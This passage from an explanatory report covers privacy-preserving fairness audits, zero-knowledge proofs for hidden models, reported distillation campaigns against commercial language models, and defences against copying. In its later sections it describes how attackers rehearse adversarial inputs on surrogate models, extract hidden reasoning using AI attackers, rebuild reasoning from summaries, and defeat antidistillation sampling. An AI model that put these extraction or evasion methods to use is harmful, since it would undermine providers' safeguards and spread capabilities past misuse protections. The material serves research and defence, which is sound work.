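For their experiments, Ajarra and Basu trained linear models, random forests and small neural networks on three datasets: COMPAS, with two groups; German Credit, a set of loan applicants whom they divided into four groups by sex and marital status; and a set of student records. After 1,000 queries, the cross-group audit generally had a much smaller error than direct estimation or reconstruction, except when reconstruction identified the model exactly and so had almost no error. On a linear COMPAS model, the cross-group audit was off by 0.002 percentage points and Yan and Zhang's method by 0.005, a difference too small to matter in practice.

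The cross-group audit also exposed far fewer individual decisions than reconstruction did. This is partly due to how exposure is counted, since a cross-group query never directly shows an individual decision, even when its answer implies two. Ajarra and Basu also tracked the fidelity of surrogates trained on the decisions each audit exposed. They report an advantage over Yan and Zhang's method, but show it only as curves and don't quantify it.

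A calculation suggests that the protection is modest. If the auditor has no idea whether the model will approve or refuse anyone, two decisions contain two bits. Half of the pairs then give a non-zero answer, and each answer leaks 1.5 bits on average. Ten separate pairs would leak about 15 of the 20 bits in the opening example, compared with 3 for the gap alone. If the lender approves only 5% of applicants, a zero almost always means two refusals, so the auditor can usually infer both decisions even from an ambiguous answer.

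More groups make the leakage worse. The auditor learns the difference between each pair of groups, so the only outcomes it can't tell apart are approval for every group and refusal for every group. With four groups, as in German Credit, 14 of the 16 possible outcomes reveal all four decisions.

### When some of the answers are false

To cope with false answers, the auditor can ask about many similar pairs and take the most common answer. Suppose the owner falsifies each answer with probability $p$, and a similar pair has a different true answer with probability $\rho$. A single answer is then wrong with probability at most $\beta = p + \rho - p\rho$. For $N$ questions and an allowed failure probability $\delta$, Ajarra and Basu's method needs

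$$R = \frac{2}{(1-2\beta)^2}\,\ln\frac{2N}{\delta}$$

answers per question. With 100 questions and with $\rho$ and $\delta$ both at 0.05, this comes to 33 answers per question if the owner falsifies 10% of them, 153 at 30%, 847 at 40% and 8,192 at 45%. The cost grows without limit as $\beta$ approaches one half. (The paper's commentary on the theorem has this backwards and describes the cost as rising when corruption falls.)

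In the hardest test on the linear COMPAS model, the owner falsified each answer with 40% probability. The cross-group audit's average error rose from 1.9 to 2.1 percentage points, and the owner failed to hide the unfairness in any of the five runs. Reconstruction's error rose from zero to 7.4 points under the same attack, so it was more accurate than the cross-group audit with an honest owner but much less accurate with a dishonest one.

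These results are encouraging, but they don't confirm the guarantee. At 40% corruption, the formula requires at least 377 similar pairs for each question, and the neighbourhoods in the experiments held only 256. The simulated owner also lied at random, whereas an owner who lied consistently about all similar pairs would win the majority vote.

Someone also has to enforce the restricted interface. If the auditor receives both decisions and promises to look only at the difference, the owner has no protection, but if the owner does the subtraction, the auditor has to trust the result. The restriction is also pointless if the auditor can query the same model as an ordinary customer, so it suits an internal credit model better than a public service. The evidence so far covers only small models and a single measure of fairness.

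An owner could reveal less by reporting only each group's approval rate over a large sample chosen by the auditor. The owner must not let the auditor submit two samples that differ by one person, since the change in the rate would reveal the decision about that person. The larger problem is that the auditor can't check whether the reported rates are correct.

### Proving a property of a hidden model

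A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing why. In an audit, the secret is the model's weights, and the statement might be that approval rates on a given set of applicants differ by less than two points. The procedure usually has four steps:

1. The owner publishes a commitment to the weights, a short string that reveals nothing about them but that the owner can't later match to different weights.
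2. The auditor specifies the test and, if it needs data, supplies the data.
3. The owner runs the test privately and produces a proof that the committed model gave the reported result.
4. The auditor checks the proof against the commitment.

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) presents ZkAudit, a system that also covers the model's training. The owner commits to the training data and the final weights, and proves that training on that data produced those weights. Auditors can then request any computation on the data and weights, though an owner would presumably refuse one that returned the weights.

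Checking a ZkAudit proof takes about a hundredth of a second, but producing one is slow. For MobileNet v2, an image classifier with roughly 3.5 million parameters, proving one training step on one image took between 48 and 328 seconds, depending on the numerical precision. A full audit of whether a film recommender was suppressing an item cost $0.42 for an estimate within five percentage points and $10.59 for one within a single point. An audit that compared two training runs of the recommender cost $8,456, because the owner had to prove both runs. A demographic audit cost $108, based on a dataset of 1,020 flower pictures. It summarised the training data and didn't measure differences in the model's decisions between groups. ZkAudit reveals the model's architecture and doesn't detect tampered training data.

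*FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) gives each customer a certificate about their own case. It states how far the customer's other details could change before the decision could depend on a protected attribute such as sex. The model's owner calculates this distance by searching outwards from the customer's details, through the linear pieces of a ReLU network, until the decision changes. On German Credit, a certificate took 1.17 minutes to produce and took up 43.5 kilobytes. The largest networks tested had two hidden layers of at most eight neurons each, and the number of linear pieces grows exponentially with the number of neurons. The certificate also doesn't measure the parity gap. A lender could treat men and women with the same finances alike and still approve fewer women, if women in its market had lower incomes.

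Other systems prove the parity gap directly. *ZK-SR117* (2026) proved it for 32,768 real US mortgage applications from 2022, dividing them among 32 proofs that took less than four seconds each. The proved gap was within 0.3 percentage points of the true gap.

### The proved model and the deployed one

A valid proof can still mislead if the model's owner knows the test data in advance. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) found six of nine published schemes at least partly vulnerable for this reason, and they recommend fresh test data independent of the model and its training. This is the cryptographic version of the problem Godinot and colleagues found with flexible models, which can behave well on an audit set and differently elsewhere.

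The owner could also prove one model fair and serve customers with another. The commitment prevents this only if the owner proves that each answer came from the committed model, which takes a lot of computation. *OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) estimates that even a highly optimised proof system would need about nine minutes per answer for ResNet-101, a fairly large image classifier.

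Their own system postpones most of this work. Customers get their answers almost immediately and give the auditor commitments to their queries, so the owner can't alter the record. The auditor later picks some answers at random, and the owner has to prove that the committed model produced them. If the owner had used a different model for 5% of customers, 100 random checks would have a 99.4% chance of catching at least one such answer, whether there were ten thousand customers or ten million. The audit also measures the gap on real customers' queries, so the owner can't prepare for a known test set.

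The largest model that Franzese and colleagues tested with OATH had 42.5 million parameters. Customers waited 0.23 seconds, and the later audit took an average of 9.7 seconds per query. With FairProof, customers waited almost four minutes on a network of 130 parameters. *FairZK* (2025) reports proofs 96 to 161 times faster than OATH's in its own tests, and points out that OATH needs an auditor to stay online while customers use the service.

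A language model with 70 billion parameters is more than 1,600 times as large as the largest model in the OATH tests, and it writes text instead of giving a score. The auditor would also have to express the property being audited as an exact computation, which is easy for an approval rate but much harder for dangerous advice. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends checking a sample when a system answers a constant stream of queries, and using secure hardware when the parties are willing to trust it. Full zero-knowledge audits are for on-demand checks where the parties want to trust only the cryptography.

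A zero-knowledge audit keeps the weights from the auditor, but it doesn't stop customers from copying the model using its ordinary answers. For example, a bank could prove the parity gap of a logistic model without disclosing its weights, but a customer who saw the model's probabilities could still recover every weight.

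## Copies used for theft and for preparing attacks

A company that sells access to a language model has to show its answers to customers, some of whom are competitors. In autumn 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft were blocking accounts they suspected of links to the Chinese developer DeepSeek, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI say they blocked suspicious accounts possibly linked to Deepseek*. Since then, US companies and agencies have made much larger accusations against Chinese developers.

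### The reported campaigns

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three companies of sending Claude over 16 million queries through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Queries to Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading other answers, rewording politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
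| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding and tool use by AI agents |

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and says the companies bought it from resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. To identify the companies, Anthropic says it compared internet addresses and details attached to the requests, traced some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers, and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It says it caught MiniMax while the campaign was still running, and that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. Anthropic published none of the underlying records, so outsiders can judge whether its method sounds reasonable but can't check the result.

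Some of this activity is not strictly extraction. DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers for a model in training, which would not necessarily learn to write like Claude. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, lists cleaning training data as another such use.

OpenAI told US lawmakers in February 2026 that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on its models, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). In September, OpenAI described a separate case in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. The operators wanted the reasoning that its models produce before answering, which OpenAI hides from customers. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) reports that activity began at a low level on July 1, and that OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000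 users on July 24 and 25. The number of users had reached 15,000 by July 28, when OpenAI stopped the campaign. The company attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot, but it published no technical evidence for this and told CyberScoop that it was withholding further details for security reasons.

The US government made the broadest accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation was the core of the companies' development strategy. The advisory lists the models and skills that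 the companies targeted, but it doesn't explain how the agencies reached their conclusions about DeepSeek and Moonshot.

The lists also contain oddities that make the advisory harder to rely on for details, though they don't refute the accusation. The advisory dates DeepSeek's copying for its R1 and V3 models to between late 2024 and mid-2025, yet its list for DeepSeek includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 but updated both models later, so the agencies may have meant the updates. Even so, Sonnet 4.5 came out after the period they give. Moonshot's list includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away under a permissive licence.

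### How much of the rivals' progress copying explains

The dispute intensified after Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in mid-July 2026. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop K3 (SiliconANGLE, *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI*, 2026). Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable had come out on July 1 and K3 on July 15. He joked that doing the research, distillation, training and release in 15 days would be a Guinness record, according to the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 (*白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*).

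The dates make it very unlikely that Moonshot built K3 from Fable's answers. The answers could still have played a smaller role, because a developer can fine-tune a nearly finished model in days, and MiniMax's change of target shows how quickly a company can start collecting answers. The campaign that OpenAI described peaked after K3's release, so it can't have contributed much to that model. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported that researchers pointed to the lack of evidence for the accusation, and that some drew attention to K3's technical innovations.

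The Chinese government made a similar objection. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), a spokesperson said that the accusations had no evidence or legal basis, and that US companies had distilled Chinese models too. When the September advisory appeared, the ministry called distillation a neutral technique used worldwide, accused Washington of trying to suppress competition, and threatened countermeasures, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run Global Times.

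The accusers have a commercial interest. Anthropic competes with the companies it named, and it uses their alleged copying to argue for export controls on advanced chips, which would slow those companies down. It says their progress depends "in significant part" on American models and therefore doesn't show that the controls are failing. Anthropic doesn't estimate how much distillation contributed, though its argument depends on that amount.

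The volume of text could have been useful. CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI that the 16 million queries yielded 150 to 400 billion tokens. The research group Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 6.4 billion tokens to fine-tune R1, and CNAS says that even a third of Lambert's total would be orders of magnitude larger. But the three companies did not take equal shares. At Lambert's average of roughly 9,400 to 25,000 tokens per query, DeepSeek's 150,000 queries would have yielded 1.4 to 3.8 billion tokens, less than the R1 dataset, and MiniMax's would have yielded at least 120 billion.

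Measuring the effect of distillation is much harder than counting tokens. According to CNAS, a proper test would train the same model twice, with and without the copied data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and require data that no outsider has. Comparing finished models doesn't settle the question either. Chinese models come closest to American ones in coding and science, but that may be because those skills are easier to distil or because Chinese developers concentrated on them. CNAS still thinks the evidence is strong enough to act on, since competent companies would hardly spend so much on something that didn't work. This is a fair reason to think that distillation helps, but it doesn't show that it is the core of any company's strategy. A contributor to the law and security journal Just Security who favours sanctions concedes in *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* that the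 public record doesn't yet show how central distillation is to any particular company.

The most direct evidence so far is a delay at Z.AI, which had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model of about 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026 but missed the date. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites a single anonymous source familiar with the matter, who blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation. In the same week, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model a quarter of GLM-5.5's size, and said it performed as well as models with two to three trillion parameters.

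### Contracts, laws and sanctions

Anthropic, OpenAI and the three agencies all say the copying breached terms of service. A provider can close the account for such a breach and perhaps sue for damages, but a lawsuit is of limited use against a foreign company that signed up under false names. Whether copying also breaks US law depends on the statute and on how the copier got access.

Copyright is a weak basis for a claim because US law protects only works with a human author, so a provider would struggle to claim ownership of text that its model wrote. Trade secret law is more promising. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 permits reverse engineering but treats misrepresentation as an improper way to obtain a secret, so the fake accounts matter. In *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020), a federal appeals court held that using a program to collect millions of insurance quotes from a public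 website could be misappropriation, even though anyone could look up a single quote. A model's answers resemble those quotes, but a provider would still have to show that the answers together form a trade secret.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US federal hacking law, probably doesn't apply to someone who merely uses permitted access for a forbidden purpose, because the Supreme Court narrowed the law in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A provider would have a better case against someone it had banned who returned under a new name.

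The same rules affect auditors. OpenAI's terms forbid customers to reverse engineer its models or to use outputs to develop competing ones. An auditor who builds a surrogate isn't competing, but may well be reverse engineering. OpenAI defines adversarial distillation as the systematic, unauthorised use of a model's outputs to help "train, reproduce, or improve another model", which would cover an unauthorised surrogate built for an audit. CNAS's definition would not, because it applies only to development for a foreign adversary or for organisations under that adversary's jurisdiction. Auditors are unlikely to be prosecuted for breaking terms of service alone. *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020) was brought by researchers who wanted to use fictitious accounts to test job sites for discrimination, and a federal district court interpreted the hacking statute as not covering such breaches.

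The White House set out its policy on April 23, 2026, in National Security and Technology Memorandum 4 (NSTM-4), which Kratsios signed. The memorandum stated that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running industrial-scale campaigns to distil American models. It said the government would share information with US companies, help them coordinate, develop best practices with them and "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable. The memorandum imposed no penalties.

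A day earlier, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The bill would give the executive branch 180 days to determine who had carried out extraction attacks, and would require a public list of the attackers. Officials would then decide whether to put those companies on the Entity List, which restricts exports to foreign organisations. The president could also freeze their assets. As Just Security points out, the government can already do both under existing law, so the bill's main contribution would be a regular public account of the evidence.

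The administration has been cautious about using those powers. It considered putting DeepSeek on the Entity List for helping China's military and intelligence services, but held back to avoid escalating tensions, according to *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China’s military and intelligence* (Collins, 2026). By mid-October it had not listed any Chinese model developer for distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026). A Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19 may hurt the same companies more, although it does not address copying. It requires licences for access to large amounts of computing power from advanced US chips in overseas data centres. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access entirely, The Business Times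 reported.

### Whether copying spreads dangerous capabilities

Governments care about copying partly because it can spread dangerous abilities. Anthropic argues that a distilled model can acquire these abilities without the original's safeguards against misuse. If its developer publishes the weights, anyone can use those abilities, and no government can withdraw them. CNAS adds that other developers can distil the copy in turn.

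A copier who asks a safeguarded model how to make a weapon should get a refusal instead of the knowledge. The campaigns that Anthropic described aimed mostly at coding, reasoning and tool use, which are ordinary commercial skills. But coding is also useful for attacking computers, and no filter can remove that use without making the model worse at legitimate work.

Refusals don't necessarily keep the more specialised dangers contained either. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) trained open models on answers that a safeguarded frontier model gave. On hazardous chemistry tasks, this closed about 40% of the gap between the open model and an unrestricted frontier model. The result supports the concern about proliferation, although the copies remained well behind the original. According to the Washington Examiner's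 *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), NSTM-4 similarly acknowledged that the copiers in the Chinese campaigns could not replicate the full capabilities of American models.

The claim about safeguards is less certain. Anthropic writes that distilled models are "unlikely to retain those safeguards" but reports no measurements. The copies of Meditron and ChatGPT described earlier provide mixed evidence, and the result apparently depends on whether the training examples included refusals. Someone collecting coding examples has little reason to include refusals.

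Some Chinese models have weak safeguards. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government testing body, found in its *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025) that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. This doesn't show that distillation caused the difference, since a developer that trained entirely on its own data could also neglect safety training. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, users can remove its safeguards by fine-tuning, so the decision to publish probably affects proliferation more than whether the safeguards survived copying.

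### Rehearsing an attack on a surrogate

Attackers can rehearse on a surrogate because inputs that fool it often fool the target as well. A simple image classifier shows why.

Suppose a classifier looks at images of 784 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. It multiplies every brightness by a weight, adds up the results and answers "seven" if the total is positive. Suppose too that every weight is either 0.05 or −0.05. An attacker who knows the sign of each weight can change every pixel by 0.1 in the harmful direction, which lowers the total by $784 \times 0.1 \times 0.05 = 3.92$. An attacker with a surrogate knows the signs only where the two models agree. If they agree on a share $a$ of the signs, the total falls by

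$$3.92\,(2a-1),$$

because each wrong guess cancels a right one.

| Share of signs that agree | Fall in the total |
|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 0 on average |
| 63% | 1.02 |
| 75% | 1.96 |
| 100% | 3.92 |

Random changes of the same size would typically move the total by only about 0.14 in either direction. A surrogate that gets three-quarters of the signs right is therefore 14 times as effective as random changes. If the total for an image starts at 1, getting 63% of the signs right is enough to change the answer.

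Networks trained for the same task tend to rely on the same patterns, including some that people don't notice. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They altered images to fool one network, labelled each with that network's wrong answer, and trained a new network only on these images. Almost every label looked wrong to a person, but the new network still classified ordinary images far better than chance. The alterations must therefore have contained patterns that help to identify objects. Another network that has learned those patterns from ordinary images is likely to respond to the same alterations.

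Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2017) gave the classic demonstration against commercial services in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*. They had the company MetaMind train a classifier of handwritten digits, then trained a surrogate using only the labels it returned. After 6,400 queries, the surrogate identified 81% of test digits correctly. They then altered images to fool the surrogate, and MetaMind's classifier got 84% of them wrong. Attacks on similar classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google succeeded 96% and 89% of the time after 800 queries. These results show that a mediocre copy can be good enough for an attack, but digits are an easy target and the alterations were fairly strong, so the rates are weak evidence about modern systems.

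A surrogate's effectiveness depends only partly on how closely it agrees with the target. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2019) found in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* that attacks transferred better when the two models' gradients pointed in similar directions, which corresponds to the agreement between signs in the example. Transfer also depended on how vulnerable the target was, and simpler surrogates often worked better than complex ones. However, in tests on commercial cloud services, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) found in *Transfer Attacks Revisited* that simpler surrogates did not reliably help and that no single design was best.

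An attack that aims for a particular wrong answer transfers less easily than one that aims for any wrong answer. In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) improved such targeted attacks by training the surrogate to resist small changes to its input, without making it a closer copy of the target. Every attack on a perfect copy would transfer, but an attacker with an imperfect copy may gain more from choosing a suitable surrogate than from using more queries to match the target more closely.

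Attacks also transfer between language models.

Auditors use the same property to save queries. They can search a surrogate for failures as long as they like, then test each promising case with one query to the target. A failure that transfers is a real failure of the target, however poor the surrogate was. If nothing transfers, the auditors have learned much less, because the target may have weaknesses that the surrogate lacks.

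### The scale of campaigns and audits

Only the largest copying campaigns are far bigger than ordinary audits. The figures below for measuring gaps assume random sampling, 95% confidence and approval rates of 50%.

| Activity | Queries |
|---|---|
| Copying a 100-feature lending model that returns probabilities | 101 |
| Measuring a gap between two groups to within 5 points | 1,540 |
| Building the surrogate that fooled MetaMind's classifier | 6,400 |
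| Asking each question in the MMLU test set once | about 14,000 |
| Suspicious prompts that OpenAI saw on July 24 and 25 | 16,000 |
| Measuring a gap between two groups to within 1 point | 38,400 |
| One campaign reported by Google, according to CNAS | over 100,000 |
| DeepSeek's campaign, according to Anthropic | over 150,000 |
| Comparing 20 groups to within 1 point | 384,000 |
| Moonshot's campaign, according to Anthropic | over 3.4 million |
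| MiniMax's campaign, according to Anthropic | over 13 million |

A fairness audit of 20 groups takes more queries than DeepSeek's alleged campaign against Claude, but it would extract far less text. A decision to approve or refuse is one word, while Lambert's estimate implies many thousands of tokens per query in the campaigns.

Spreading queries over many accounts also makes a campaign look smaller. The campaigns Anthropic described averaged about 670 queries per account, and the users OpenAI flagged on July 24 and 25 sent about four prompts each. To measure one gap to within a point, an auditor using a single account under their own name would send 38,400 queries, more than 50 times as many as the average account in the campaigns Anthropic described.

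## Defences that change or withhold the answers

A provider that can't tell copiers from customers can still make its answers less useful for training a surrogate, either by returning less information with each answer or by changing the answer. Honest customers usually get the same reduced or altered answers, so the provider has to weigh the protection against the loss to those customers. Altered answers may also mislead auditors about how the model normally behaves.

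### Returning less information

A provider that returns probabilities can round them. Three exact probabilities were enough to copy the lender's model in the earlier example. Rounding them changes what the copier recovers:

| Probabilities returned | Weights recovered | Bias recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 0.269, 0.731, 0.119 | 2.00 and −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 0.27, 0.73, 0.12 | 1.99 and −1.00 | −0.99 |
| 0.3, 0.7, 0.1 | 1.69 and −1.35 | −0.85 |

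Rounding the model's outputs to one decimal place makes the copy inaccurate, but the copier can correct it by using extra queries to find inputs at which the rounded output changes. Returning only a label is the most extreme form of rounding, and even then copying a linear model takes few queries.

*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) notes that many language model providers have restricted access to log-probabilities, which had helped outsiders recover a model's last layer. Anthropic has also stopped letting customers write the opening words of an answer, starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

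Auditors lose these features too. Suppose a model gives a dangerous one-word answer to some question once in 1,000 attempts. An auditor who could see the probability of that word would find the problem in one query. An auditor who sees only text needs about 3,000 queries for a 95% chance of seeing the answer at least once.

Shortening the answers gives little protection. When Jiang capped them at 512 or 1,024 tokens, the student model's scores on tests of mathematics, programming and conversation stayed within 7% of their level without the cap. Jiang tried nine defences, and only removing the written working had a large effect, which was limited to mathematics.

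A provider can also refuse to answer questions on a whole subject. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, cite Anthropic's report that a rival failed to copy Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity skills because the model refused to answer cybersecurity questions. They consider this a sensible tradeoff for one dangerous subject. It also shuts out legitimate security researchers, and a provider could hardly do the same for programming or mathematics in general.

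### Hiding the reasoning

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google show customers a summary of a model's reasoning and hide the full text. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) tests how much less a copier learns from the summaries. OpenAI trained two student models from the same starting model on an Astra-class model's programming and defensive security work, one with summaries of the reasoning and the other with the full text. Both then had a little reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems repeatedly and training makes its successful attempts more likely. The scores below come from a Japanese news report on the work, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026).

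| Security test | Stage | Trained on summaries | Trained on full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench | After | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro | After | 30.6% | 38.4% |

These scores are for students allowed to reason for up to about 520,000 tokens. With a limit of about 16,000 tokens, the student trained on summaries did better on ExploitBench, scoring 18.0% against 13.6% for the student trained on full reasoning. Training on full reasoning may teach a student an approach that helps only when it has enough tokens to finish.

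Javaheri and colleagues found that summaries gave much less protection. They had a weak model expand each summary and final answer into a plausible chain of steps, which didn't have to match the hidden one. They then trained a student with 3 billion parameters on these chains and applied reinforcement learning. On two difficult mathematics tests, the student did about as well as one trained on the full reasoning. This held for an open teacher and for two commercial ones, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini.

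The two findings are compatible. OpenAI's student apparently learned from the unaltered summaries, while Javaheri and colleagues filled in the missing steps first. Mathematics problems also need far shorter reasoning than finding a way to exploit a browser. Nobody has yet shown whether expanded summaries would work as well for large models on long security tasks, which is the case that worries OpenAI most.

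A copier may also try to get the hidden text itself, as the operators of the campaign against OpenAI did in July 2026. In response, OpenAI trains its models to refuse such requests and uses classifiers to check prompts, answers and the data that a model sends to outside tools. In GPT-6.2, it also ties reasoning to the conversation that produced it, so if a customer changes an earlier message, the system discards the reasoning that followed.

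OpenAI tested these safeguards by having six AI models act as attackers. The models adapted their approach to the target's responses and had only the information an outside user would have.

| What the attackers tried to obtain | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from an earlier prompt | 54.0% succeeded | 0.2% succeeded |
| Reasoning about the current prompt | 22.9% | 0.9% |

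OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious prompts on two days in July. At these rates, the same number of attempts to extract reasoning from earlier prompts would have yielded about 8,600 pieces of hidden reasoning before the changes and about 32 after them. The test doesn't show how much of this drop came from the new safeguards and how much from the new model. It also measured only whether attackers obtained the reasoning itself, so it doesn't show whether the changes hinder someone who copies the model from summaries.

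These defences also cause problems for honest developers. Many shorten or tidy a long conversation as it grows, and with GPT-6.2 this can discard the model's reasoning. The model then has to redo that reasoning, which takes more time and money and can make the answer worse. OpenAI did not publish how often its safeguards block legitimate requests. Anthropic, which introduced similar classifiers in October, put its own figure below 0.1%, but it charges customers for the requests it blocks. The rate for auditors is probably higher, since they often ask a model to explain how it reached an answer.

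In *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, O’Shei (2026) objects that customers pay for the hidden reasoning and need it to notice when an autonomous agent starts to go wrong. The objection is stronger for safety audits, because an auditor looking for signs of deception has to rely on a summary and can't check what it left out.

### Noise and deliberate errors

The simplest way to alter an answer is to add random noise to the probabilities. If the noise is fresh each time, the copier can repeat a query and average the answers. A typical error of 5 percentage points shrinks to half a point after 100 repeats. A provider can prevent this by always giving the same noisy answer to the same input. But a simple model has few unknowns, so a copier who queries many different inputs can still average most of the noise away.

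Paraphrasing is the nearest equivalent for text. Jiang had a second model rewrite each answer before the student was trained on it. Even with the heaviest rewriting, the student solved 69.4% of the mathematics problems, compared with 67.8% when trained on the original answers. This is consistent with students learning mainly from an answer's content, which a paraphrase is meant to preserve.

Jiang also replaced 5%, 15% or 30% of the answers with plausible wrong ones. At 30%, the student's conversation score fell from 8.20 to 7.63 out of 10, but its programming score rose slightly, from 91.5% without the defence to 93.9%. The provider's own customers would also get wrong answers to 30% of their questions. Jiang's copier didn't try to filter out bad answers, and one that did would probably do better.

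### Antidistillation sampling

Most random errors fall on tokens that make little difference to the student model. Savani, Trockman and colleagues proposed a more targeted method in *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025). As the model generates text, the method favours tokens that should do the most harm to any student trained on them.

Training a student on a token $t$ after a text $x$ moves its weights $\theta$ a small step in the direction that makes $t$ more likely. If $L(\theta)$ is the student's error on some task, such as school mathematics, the step changes that error roughly in proportion to

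$$\Delta(t) = \nabla L(\theta)\cdot\nabla \ln P_\theta(t \mid x).$$

A positive $\Delta(t)$ means that learning the token makes the student worse at the task. The provider doesn't know which student the copier will train, so it calculates $\Delta$ for a small model of its own, the proxy. It can do this cheaply by comparing the proxy with a version whose weights it has nudged to perform worse. Tokens that the worse version considers more likely get higher scores. The provider then picks each token with probability proportional to

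$$P_{\text{target}}(t \mid x)\; e^{\lambda \Delta(t)},$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the defence. At zero, the model writes as usual.

Suppose the model has just written "7 × 2 is". With invented harm scores, the formula gives these probabilities for the next token:

| Next token | Harm score | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 0.5$ | $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | −1 | 90% | 74% | 38% |
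| fourteen | 0.5 | 8% | 14% | 15% |
| 15 | 3 | 2% | 12% | 46% |

The formula does not account for whether a token is correct. Only the model's own probabilities keep the answer sensible, and their influence weakens as $\lambda$ rises. Honest customers therefore get more mistakes, and the provider also has to run the proxy alongside its model.

Zico Kolter, one of the method's designers, gave an example in a talk, *Antidistillation Sampling*. When the method was applied at a strength that left the teacher with 80% accuracy, the student's accuracy fell from 62% to about 45%. Most of the teacher's text looked reasonable, but fragments of computer code appeared in problems about schoolchildren's money. For the same loss of teacher accuracy, the method damages students more than simply making the teacher's choice of words more random, so the targeting works. Kolter expected that copiers could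 get round the method.

### When the copier adapts

Libon and colleagues repeated the original experiment with more capable copiers. They tested on 5,231 school mathematics problems and used only defence strengths that left the teacher with at least 70% accuracy. They argue that a claim about a defence is meaningless unless it specifies how many queries the copier can make, how many different questions the copier has, and what the interface allows.

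Basic cleaning of the collected text recovered much of the student's lost accuracy and required no extra queries. At the three mildest strengths of the defence, a copier who could make twice as many queries as there were questions recovered almost all of it. Being able to write the start of the model's answer added about five percentage points, and with enough queries the copier then recovered almost everything at every strength tested. The defence could therefore look strong or nearly useless, depending on what the copier was assumed to be able to do.

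Retrying is hard to prevent because honest customers who need a correct answer will also ask again if the defence makes one less likely. Stronger defences make these customers send more queries, so a copier can send more without standing out. Libon and colleagues allowed the copier only as many queries as such a customer would need on average, and at the higher defence strengths that was enough for a nearly full recovery.

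Javaheri and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train student models further after they had copied a teacher. They poisoned the answers of the teacher, which had 1.5 billion parameters, at three strengths that cut its performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. Poisoning at any strength initially made the student worse. After reinforcement learning, the students trained at the two lower strengths performed almost as well as one trained on clean answers. At the highest strength the damage lasted, but the teacher was also useless to customers. Javaheri and colleagues think that even a 10% loss would be too much for a provider to accept.

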